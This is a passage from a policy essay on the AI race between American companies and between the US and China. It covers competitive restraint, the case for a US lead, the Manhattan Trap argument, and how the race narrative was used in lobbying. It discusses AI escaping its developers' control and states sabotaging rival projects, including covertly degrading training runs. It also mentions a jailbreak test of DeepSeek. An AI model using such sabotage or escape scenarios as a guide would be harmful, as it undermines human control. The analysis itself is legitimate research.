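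Calvin also complains about compute deals worth $500 billion, an in-house chip team, the loss of the pause commitment and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business and that the policy changes gave Anthropic flexibility it needed. He accepted that the company could have handled some of the rest better. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic made substantial sacrifices, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced it to act.

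Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Anthropic was winning the race and had not delayed its IPO. Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals for the industry would all benefit Anthropic. That is a good reason to examine them closely, but some benefit to the company doesn't prove bad faith, because a race to the top is supposed to make safety profitable.

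This evidence suggests that competition has spread some relatively undemanding practices, such as publishing frameworks and testing for dangerous abilities, but has done much less for demanding ones. The two most demanding examples of restraint, by Anthropic in April and OpenAI in August, both involved unusually strong hacking abilities, and neither company promised to show the same restraint again regardless of what its rivals did.

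### Which rival the companies respond to

Anthropic and OpenAI each face the most direct pressure from the other. They sell similar products to the same customers, recruit from the same pool of researchers and have both been preparing to sell shares. When Anthropic commented after a White House accord on superintelligence that "you can't do safety from second place", it was in the lead and the company closest to overtaking it was also American.

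China matters more in the argument against stopping altogether. In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause undesirable partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Yet he wants American companies to slow down, which implies he thinks their lead over China leaves some room to do so. Fear of China limits how much he would slow down, while competition among American companies affects what Anthropic can do from month to month.

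The written commitments do not distinguish between American and Chinese developers. OpenAI's clause covers "another frontier AI developer", and Anthropic's second commitment depends on "all competitors" with highly capable models. A single careless developer in either country could therefore release Anthropic from the duty to match its rivals' precautions. Even if every American company had agreed to be careful, a Chinese developer could plausibly have this effect, since the best Chinese models are only months behind.

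The race to the top has less influence in China. A researcher who turns down DeepSeek for Anthropic could in principle deliver Amodei's message, but Anthropic doesn't sell to companies based in China, so it cannot use customers there to put pressure on Chinese rivals. In FLI's Summer 2025 index, DeepSeek and Zhipu both scored zero on existential safety.

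## The argument that staying ahead is the safe course

Some of the people who worry most about AI disasters also want the United States to stay well ahead of China, because they think a large lead would make the technology safer. Their argument runs as follows:

- Advanced AI will shift the balance of power between states.
- It would be worse for an authoritarian state to have the most powerful AI than for a democracy to have it.
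- A country with a large lead can slow down when its AI looks dangerous.
- In a close race, no country can.
- The United States and its allies should therefore widen their lead.

Even if the first four statements are true, the conclusion follows only if the lead lasts, the leader uses it for safety, and the attempt to widen it does not provoke something worse than a close race.

### From the entente to a two-year lead

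Leopold Aschenbrenner gave a stark version of the argument in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and he expects China to make an all-out effort once its leaders understand this. He thinks safety problems during an intelligence explosion might require a delay of, say, six months. A country with a two-year lead could wait that long and still be 18 months ahead, while one with a two-month lead would fall four months behind.

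Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States then use its lead to make a deal. Once it was clear that the country would win, it would offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with its rivals and stay out of their affairs. In return, the rivals would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI.

In October 2024, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, even its worst adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the competition. Amodei thought even a temporary advantage might be enough. He hoped that, at best, the strategy would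 lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War.

In January 2026, Amodei was still arguing that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, gave the strategy a target: a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, when the company expects transformative AI to have arrived. It describes two possible futures:

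| | Democracies far ahead | China close behind |
|---|---|---|
| American policy | Tighter chip controls and action against distillation | Loopholes stay open or controls loosen |
| Gap between the best models | 12 to 24 months and growing | A few months |
| World market | American AI dominates outside a few autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centres win a fast-growing share |
| Cybersecurity | American defenders close many of the holes that Chinese hackers use | AI strengthens China's already capable hacking forces |
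| Rules for AI | Democracies set them and have more leverage over Beijing | Authoritarian governments shape them |

In the first future, China would not match a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030. If abilities doubled every six months, a 12-month lag would leave China's best model at 25% of the American level, and a 24-month lag at about 6%. In May 2026, Anthropic put the actual American lead at several months or more. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competition, which is a reason to check its argument carefully.

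### Does a lead in models become dominance?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of military advantage. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue rivals using cyberweapons or advanced drones but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could neutralise those as well. The United States would probably need a strategic monopoly to have a decisive strategic advantage over China, since a country that can still destroy American cities can refuse American demands.

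Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive.

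The comparison works less well for China. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had spent years building its equipment and training people to use it. A superintelligent AI might design a missile interceptor in a day, but somebody would still have to make thousands of them. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to do this, which means much of his argument depends on rapid progress in robotics as well as AI research.

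Nuclear forces change slowly. Even modest modifications to warheads typically take a decade, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). Such delays would hold back a country leading in AI that wanted new weapons, but they would also make it hard for a threatened country to repair its deterrent in time if a rival's AI found a weakness in it.

A lead in AI may turn into power fastest in hacking, because hacking doesn't require factories. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, Beijing could have used it to find unknown flaws in critical American infrastructure. That advantage would have been serious but perhaps brief, because defenders can use the same kind of model. With access to Mythos, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

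The value of a lead also depends on how suddenly AI improves. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it came with a very rapid leap in ability. If progress were gradual, rivals could build similar systems or interfere before the gap became too wide.

Anthropic expects the contest to continue without a final victory. It describes four fronts: the quality of models, their use at home, their sale abroad and political stability during the economic upheaval. It considers model quality the most important, but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster.

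*Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, offers a framework for how AGI might strengthen or weaken either the United States or China. People arguing about who gets there first can easily overlook the possible losses. A country could have the best models and still become weaker if mass unemployment destabilised its politics or its allies bought cheaper systems from someone else.

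### Would a democratic lead be safer?

Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and those people can refuse or rebel. Anthropic and Aschenbrenner fear that AI will remove this limit on dictators' power. Aschenbrenner imagines robotic police and soldiers so obedient that no coup or uprising could succeed. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring on a large scale.

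Anthropic also thinks Chinese developers are less careful. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a US government test using a common trick for getting around safeguards, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These results are evidence of weak protection against misuse, but they are much less informative about whether a developer could control a superintelligent system.

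A superintelligence could also threaten democracy in the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman point out that whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that the United States would have over other countries. A fast, secret project would give Congress and the courts little chance to prevent this. Amodei himself wrote in 2024 that he saw "no strong reason" to think AI would inherently favour democracy and peace. The argument that a democratic lead is safer is therefore most convincing if the leading country can stay democratic.

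Comparing an American victory with a Chinese one also leaves out the possibility that nobody stays in control. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control and threatening human survival, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build one.

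An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese project to below 10% would reverse that decision, and so could viewing a loss to China as less bad. If a Chinese superintelligence would also have a 10% chance of escaping control, the United States should hold back as long as it considers Chinese dominance less than about 44% as bad as extinction.

### Would the leader use its lead for safety?

The basic race model supports the claim that close races are dangerous. But a company's lead over its nearest rival is what counts, and Anthropic's nearest rival is OpenAI. A national lead over China would therefore leave time for safety work only if a law or an agreement bound all the American companies.

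The government would also have to want this, which Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner takes for granted. They argue that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned, and note that its job cuts in early 2025 targeted most of the federal employees working on AI. The administration did later ask OpenAI and Anthropic to limit the release of models with strong hacking abilities. But those requests concerned misuse of existing models, and it is less clear that the administration would delay a more powerful model because it might be impossible to control.

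Aschenbrenner says the leader should delay and "cash in" part of its lead if safety requires it. Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028 includes no such delay. In it, the United States uses its lead to set rules, sell its technology, improve its cyber defences and put pressure on Beijing, while the gap keeps growing. In its safety policy, Anthropic promises to delay in some circumstances, but only while it has a significant lead.

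Hendrycks and colleagues describe how scientists on the Manhattan Project applied a strict safety standard after Germany, the main threat, had been defeated. Some of them still feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations suggested the real risk was lower. Nobody had to give up a lead to meet this standard, but Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk above 10% to avoid falling behind.

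### Can a lead last?

Anthropic says that Chinese developers stay close to American ones by using American chips despite the export controls and by distilling American models, and that the United States could block both.

American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, because the export rules cover sales but not remote access. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models this way in Southeast Asia. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up.

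Anthropic expects an advantage in chips to compound. A company with more compute can run more experiments, find better algorithms and build models that speed up its research. If this is right, stricter controls could widen the gap more each year.

Distillation works against this by helping followers narrow the gap, but it will not by itself put them in front, because they can learn only from the answers of existing models they can access. It also takes a lot of compute. American companies could make distillation harder by keeping their best models for internal use, though they would lose sales and outsiders would know less about what those models could do.

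Espionage is harder to stop. Aschenbrenner believes a person could explain the most important algorithmic secrets in a one-hour call, and in 2024 he thought security at American AI companies was so poor that China could steal them. He wants the companies to lock down their research. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that any company can fully protect its secrets from a superpower. The attempt could take years and drive away foreign researchers. Chinese nationals alone make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies.

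A lead in compute therefore looks easier to keep than a lead in ideas. China could steal an entire model and still lack the chips to run as many copies as the United States can. But if a rival can steal the best model at any time, the United States cannot count on having a year or two to make it safe before others use it.

### The security dilemma

Export controls and a coalition with military superiority may look to Washington like protection against an authoritarian China, but they can look to Beijing like preparation for permanent American dominance. If Beijing responds, both sides may end up worse off, a problem known as the security dilemma.

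Talk of an "eternal 1991" makes this more likely. The Soviet Union collapsed that year, and China's Communist leaders do not want the same to happen to them. Katzke and Futerman say that such language gives China and Russia good reason to worry about their security.

AI may make the dilemma worse than earlier weapons did. Rendall and colleagues point out that states can count planes and missiles but have no reliable way to measure a rival's AI. Each side could overestimate its own strength, and secret cyberattacks could leave a country weaker than it knows. Both might then enter a crisis over Taiwan expecting to win. Even an unjustified fear that AI could disable a country's nuclear weapons might make its leaders quicker to use them.

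The basic race model roughly illustrates how an attempt to increase safety could backfire. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.4. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, or 0.5. If new restrictions raise its lead to 0.3 but also raise enmity to 0.8, safety falls to about 0.38, and a disaster becomes more likely even though the lead has grown. These numbers are only an illustration, and restrictions that widened the lead without much effect on enmity would make the race safer.

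*Against Aschenbrenner* takes the objection further, arguing that his story makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. If American officials treat AI as a contest for national survival, they will favour military solutions, and China will have more reason to do the same. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, regardless of its ethics. How much American policy has influenced China's plans is a separate question that depends on evidence about what Beijing is trying to build.

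### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing from the premises usually used to support it. They accept that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, and that states understand this and care most about survival.

Under these assumptions, even an unfinished American project would threaten China's survival. China might risk a limited attack on American data centres or chip factories, using hackers or conventional weapons, hoping that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. Better secrecy could stop China from keeping up by stealing the research, but that would give it a stronger motive to attack.

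Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger:

- China does not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then it isn't racing to build it, and the United States has less reason to hurry.
- China does not know how far the American project has got. This is unlikely, because the project would need huge data centres, a lot of energy and many researchers.
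- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and the United States has no spare time for safety.

An American project that escaped attack could still fail if its developers lost control of the AI. A system able to defeat every army would be extremely dangerous to the country that built it. It would probably have to improve very quickly to gain such an advantage, which would leave little time to develop and test ways of controlling it. If the developers did keep control, their power over the rest of the country would also be dangerous.

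Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting trust dilemma with numbers. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do so, so inspections could be far from perfect. But that threshold depends heavily on the payoffs, and would rise to 50% if racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2.

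Inspections also must not reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that many arms agreements fail because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would expose other military secrets. This is less of a problem when the weapon is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and the economy does not depend on the weapon. Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence projects to meet both conditions because of their enormous data centres.

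This expectation was more plausible when they wrote in December 2024. The companies closest to superintelligence now earn tens of billions of dollars a year from their models, and each new product may also be a step towards it. Inspectors would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden training inside the same commercial data centres. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could train superintelligence with fewer chips or spread the work across many sites.

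### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect threats, rather than trust, to keep states from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state that tried to gain one could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which either superpower would have brought about its own destruction by launching a nuclear attack.

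The rivals would have a reason to do this whether or not the project was well run. Every country would be in danger if the developers lost control of the AI, and if they kept control, they could dominate every other country. Even a perfectly controllable American superintelligence could therefore provoke an attack. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues particularly oppose a new Manhattan Project, whose data centres satellites could easily spot. They doubt that China would wait quietly for the United States to finish.

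They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Spies find out what the rival project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage its data, models or chips. They could make a training run produce a disappointing model without anyone noticing an attack.
3. Hackers openly attack the cooling or power supply of its data centres.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres or the power plants that supply them.
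5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Protecting a project against all this would be very hard. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and could cost several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in.

They want states to deliberately preserve this vulnerability, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defences in 1972. Governments would make clear which projects they considered unacceptable and how they might respond. They would also build large data centres far from cities and accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that reported only whether a facility was following the rules. The standoff would give states time to arrange this and would not have to last for decades.

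*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* identifies an important difference from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear first strike makes sense only if the value of success is greater than

(I + (1 − π)D)/π,

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is the initial cost. Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. If the strike has a 10% chance of success, winning must be worth more than 910 to justify it. If the chance is 90%, the figure is only about 12. The threat of retaliation therefore keeps the peace as long as a first strike would probably fail.

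A country that has lost the race to superintelligence may have no way to retaliate. MAIM is meant to avoid this problem by having rivals act before anyone wins. This works only if they can recognise a dangerous project in time and stop it.

A bid for dominance may be difficult to recognise. Hendrycks and colleagues see the greatest danger in AI research that runs without people, but AI already does part of the research at leading companies, and no obvious event marks the point at which ordinary product development becomes a bid for dominance. A government that acts too early may start a conflict over a commercial chatbot, but if it waits for clear evidence, it may be too late.

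Rendall and colleagues also question whether cyberattacks would be enough. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and think a government might take that risk again if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

Better security could make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks. A country that protected its best model from theft could therefore remove its rival's less violent options.

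### How supporters of a lead reply

Aschenbrenner acknowledges that a race could lead to war. He expects "tremendous" incentives for a first strike, including attempts to disable an enemy's AI data centres. But he thinks China will compete whatever the United States does, and that an agreement on AI would be fragile, unlike the nuclear arms control of the 1980s. Nuclear arms control was stable because both superpowers kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. In AI, a secret head start of a few months might be decisive.

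This is a serious objection to a treaty without good inspections, but it also applies to the deal Aschenbrenner would offer China. Once the United States had won, it could break its promise of non-interference without much fear of the consequences. Chinese leaders who foresaw this would have a reason to act earlier, while they still could.

Anthropic replies that a lead would make cooperation easier. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks the talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. The moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues supports this view only if the weaker state fears a disaster enough.

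The United States can also try to stay ahead while cooperating with China. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends measures to maintain American leadership, joint guidelines with China on rapid AI progress, and preparations for verifying compliance with them. Talks on such guidelines could reduce the fear that a growing American lead creates, although China may doubt their purpose if the United States tightens its chip controls at the same time.

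Anthropic can also answer Katzke and Futerman by rejecting their main assumption. It wants a lead of a year or two in an open-ended contest, which is much less than a monopoly on superintelligence. If such a lead would not let the United States disarm China, Beijing has far less reason to risk a war over it. But then falling behind for a while would also be less disastrous for the United States. Washington could use several months of its lead for safety work without risking permanent defeat, provided that all the American companies had to slow down together.

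## How the story of a race with China spread and what it was used for

The story of an AI race is older than today's AI models. In July 2017, five years before ChatGPT, China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That September, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would "become the leader in the world". *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites both in its account of growing talk about an AI "arms race", but also notes that the Chinese plan promised a "safer, more comfortable and convenient society".

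American defence circles responded quickly. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in The Atlantic that called the contest at least as important as the space race. Sam Altman was already using the story to raise money. In 2017, he warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that the warning was "just being used as a sales pitch".

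These details come from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the fullest history of the narrative. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, is not a neutral source, because the article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor and a leading critic of the narrative, and because Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supported some of the research organisations in the story. The article discloses both facts.

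### Facebook's answer to its critics

In April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and said the United States would "fall behind Chinese competitors" if the law held back American innovation in areas such as facial recognition. Two years earlier, he had tried to win over the Chinese government, including by jogging around Tiananmen Square.

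A news photographer captured Zuckerberg's notes for the hearing, and AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) quotes them. The notes under "Break up FB?" described American technology companies as a "key asset for America" and included the claim that a break-up "strengthens Chinese companies". They are unusually good evidence of how the narrative was used, because they show that Facebook's chief executive had prepared the China argument for a question about his own company's size.

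Other companies soon made the same argument. When Congress considered several antitrust bills in 2021, the CCIA, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper calling the bills a threat to national security. Twelve former security officials sent Congress a letter with a similar message. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies. The US Chamber of Commerce later cited the "global race with China" in opposing a federal privacy bill.

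China's own policies did not fit these arguments well. Its regulators were taking antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent, and it had a growing body of data protection law. AI Now Institute claims that these laws contradict the picture of a country where technology companies face no rules, but not that they protect Chinese citizens well. The Biden administration also rejected the argument against antitrust action, saying in its July 2021 order on competition that the answer to foreign monopolies was not "the tolerance of domestic monopolization".

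### From a commission to chip controls

The narrative had more influence on national security policy. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended increasing Pentagon spending on AI fivefold, working more closely with commercial AI companies and tightening export controls on chipmaking equipment.

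The commission also thought the concentration of the American AI industry threatened the country's competitiveness, because a few companies were drawing talent away from start-ups, universities and government. The AI Now Institute argues that later policy proposals dealt with this problem only superficially. For example, a plan to give researchers shared computing power would probably have meant renting it from the same large companies.

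In autumn 2022, national security adviser Jake Sullivan named computing among the technologies most important to American security. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* treats this as the start of two years of steady restrictions on Chinese companies. The main controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment followed in October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

WIRED traced the work behind these controls to a small group of officials and researchers. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong and colleagues developed the basic race model, and had worked with Schmidt's commission. Another, Tarun Chhabra, later defended chip controls before the Senate as an Anthropic representative. Several had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group with funding from Open Philanthropy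 (now Coefficient Giving), which had also given OpenAI $30 million.

These connections help explain how the idea of a decisive race for AGI reached the White House, but they do not show that AI companies invented the idea to make money. People who had worried about advanced AI for years, when it had little commercial value, could now act on their beliefs.

Senior officials became more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation they had with President Biden's "high command" came back to China. They reported that officials also discussed misinformation and job losses, but judged every move by whether it would keep China from winning.

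### One premise, opposite policies

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model the same day. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said R1 showed that the president had been right to revoke an order that "hamstrung American AI companies". R1 is very unlikely to have been the reason for the decision, since both came on the same day.

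Sacks took the quality of DeepSeek's model to show that more rules would do American companies too much harm, but supporters of chip controls drew the opposite conclusion. In a debate reported by IT Brief, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund argued that the controls were working. She quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

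In July 2025, the administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". As Arbel and Tokson quote it, the plan says that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It calls for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and pressure on states not to regulate. It also compares the contest with the space race, although a country could have the largest ecosystem one year and lose that position the next.

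The two administrations agreed that the United States had to beat China but disagreed about what this meant:

| | Biden | Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Idea of winning | Reach AGI before China | Have the world use American chips, software and standards |
| Chip policy | Restrict sales to China and limit access for many other countries | Resume some sales to China and promote exports elsewhere |
| Main fear | Chinese developers catch up by using American chips | Chinese chipmakers grow because customers cannot buy American |
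| Likely winners | American developers worried about Chinese competition | Nvidia and other companies that sell abroad |
| Likely losers | Nvidia, Oracle and other exporters | American developers that compete with Chinese models |

The difference depends largely on how near and how decisive AGI is. If AGI is close and would give its owner lasting dominance, a chip sold to China might help it win, but if AI is an ordinary industry, refusing to sell it sends the customer to a competitor. Sriram Krishnan, another of Trump's advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks argued that it was better to have Chinese AI run on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own.

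Companies' positions on the controls mostly match their interests. Nvidia, which sells chips, called them "misguided" and said America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wanted stricter controls. Both said their preferred policy would help the United States win.

The administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China again divided people who otherwise agreed that the US was in a race with China. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the anger of national security experts at the decision, which came soon after the administration published a plan to beat China. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

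The Biden and Trump administrations were closer on state support for the industry. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that the race narrative was used mainly to oppose regulation until about 2023, and then also to justify this support. Biden wanted to make data centres easier to build and to expand the government's use of AI, with conditions on matters such as security and renewable energy. Trump kept the support but dropped many of the conditions.

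Defence companies were among those that benefited from the story of a race. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Wang published a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "Must Win the AI War". Michael Kratsios, a former managing director at Scale, became one of Trump's senior technology officials.

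### The case against AI laws

As AI companies grew, they and their investors used the China argument against laws written specifically for AI. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety before release. In 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, had already written that the greatest risk of AI was that China, rather than the West, would achieve global dominance.

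Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he mainly objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used in risky ways. The message does not show that fear of China was decisive, though the campaign may still have influenced him or the legislators who weakened the bill.

In March 2025, OpenAI used the argument more broadly in its submission to the Trump administration's Action Plan. According to Transformer, the submission mentions China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal. The company wanted faster construction of data centres, wider government use of AI and the freedom to train models on copyrighted work. OpenAI wrote that "America loses" if Chinese developers can use such data and American ones cannot.

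Data centres clearly matter to competition with China, because a country that cannot power its chips will fall behind. The copyright argument is also plausible, but OpenAI, which makes it, would benefit even without competition from China. Copyright lawsuits are expensive, and a rule protecting OpenAI from them would also help it compete with other American companies.

Republicans and Democrats both used the language of a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which the Republican Ted Cruz said America "has to beat China" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Altman, who was testifying, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". In his farewell address that January, Biden had warned about AI's dangers and said that America, not China, must lead its development. Someone could therefore accept the idea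 of a race and still support safeguards.

The industry next used the story of the race to argue against state AI laws. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Arbel and Tokson quote a lobbyist who argued that a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow America down in its race with China. They also quote the line "we can't let China get the upper hand" from advertisements. The American Edge Project, a lobbying group funded by Meta, ran its own advertisements about the race on Facebook and television.

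The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump took another approach, directing the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court.

By then the industry was also preparing for the 2026 elections. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future raised more than $100 million to support candidates who shared its "pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs of its own, including one for California.

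### What the critics say

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) was among the first papers to separate the dangers of an AI race from the dangers of talking about one. It warned that both could make conflict more likely and encourage developers to neglect safety. A developer that wrongly believes a rival is about to overtake it has the same reason to skip a safety test as one whose rival really is close. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) also argues that the race makes precautions and cooperation less likely, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

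Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he writes that the story of two countries racing to dominate the world through AI "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, but that the strong version of the story comes almost entirely from the West and does not match how China describes its own AI development. He adds that many of the people who promote the story stand to gain from investment, lighter regulation or political influence.

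The first two steps depend on evidence about China's plans, and American lobbying is not such evidence. The third step is well documented, but it only gives a reason to check the claim and doesn't prove it false. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry with groups in earlier rivalries that had privileged information, had a narrow interest in competition, and exaggerated foreign threats.

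Ó hÉigeartaigh also explains why people who disagree about AI can support the same race. Some officials expect superintelligence and a permanent advantage for whoever builds it. Others think these ideas are fantasy but still want to lead in an important industry, so both groups can vote for more data centres. He worries that this agreement hides a dangerous difference, because states cannot easily deter each other or negotiate if their leaders disagree about what is at stake. He suggests that nuclear deterrence might have failed if decision-makers within each country had disagreed widely about how destructive the weapons were.

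In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that both the Biden and Trump policies rest on the assumption that one country's gain is the other's loss. They accept that the two countries will compete, but they object that the race narrative makes rules at home look like surrender and leads Americans to overlook chances to work with China on safety.

### How the story could make itself true

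A false belief about a race could eventually create a real one. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes how this might happen:

1. American companies tell their government that the country with the best AI will dominate the others permanently.
2. Chinese leaders hear this too. If they believe it, they must expect to be dominated unless they act.
3. China invests much more in frontier AI, steals American models or, if it cannot catch up, tries to stop American progress by disrupting the supply of advanced chips.
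4. Americans see this response as proof that they were right and increase their own efforts.

Arbel and Tokson call such a belief a "hyperstition", meaning an idea that becomes true through the actions it inspires. The belief can come true this way even if everyone is sincere. An official who expects a race and prepares for one sees the other side's preparations as confirmation, without noticing that they may be a response to their own policy.

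Parts of this loop have already happened in the chip industry. After the American controls, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which are used to make chips, and in May 2024 announced a $47.5 billion fund for its semiconductor industry. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls the exchange of restrictions a "snowball effect" and warns that a cornered China will look for leverage over the United States, potentially in flash points such as the Taiwan Strait.

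This is good evidence of action and reaction, but only limited evidence for Werner's loop. China was responding to controls that cost its companies money, and it might have done so even if no American had spoken of a race. The fund was also its third large round of state investment in chips in a decade, so China had wanted its own industry for some time. Chips have many uses besides frontier AI, so a country can build chip factories without trying to build superintelligence.

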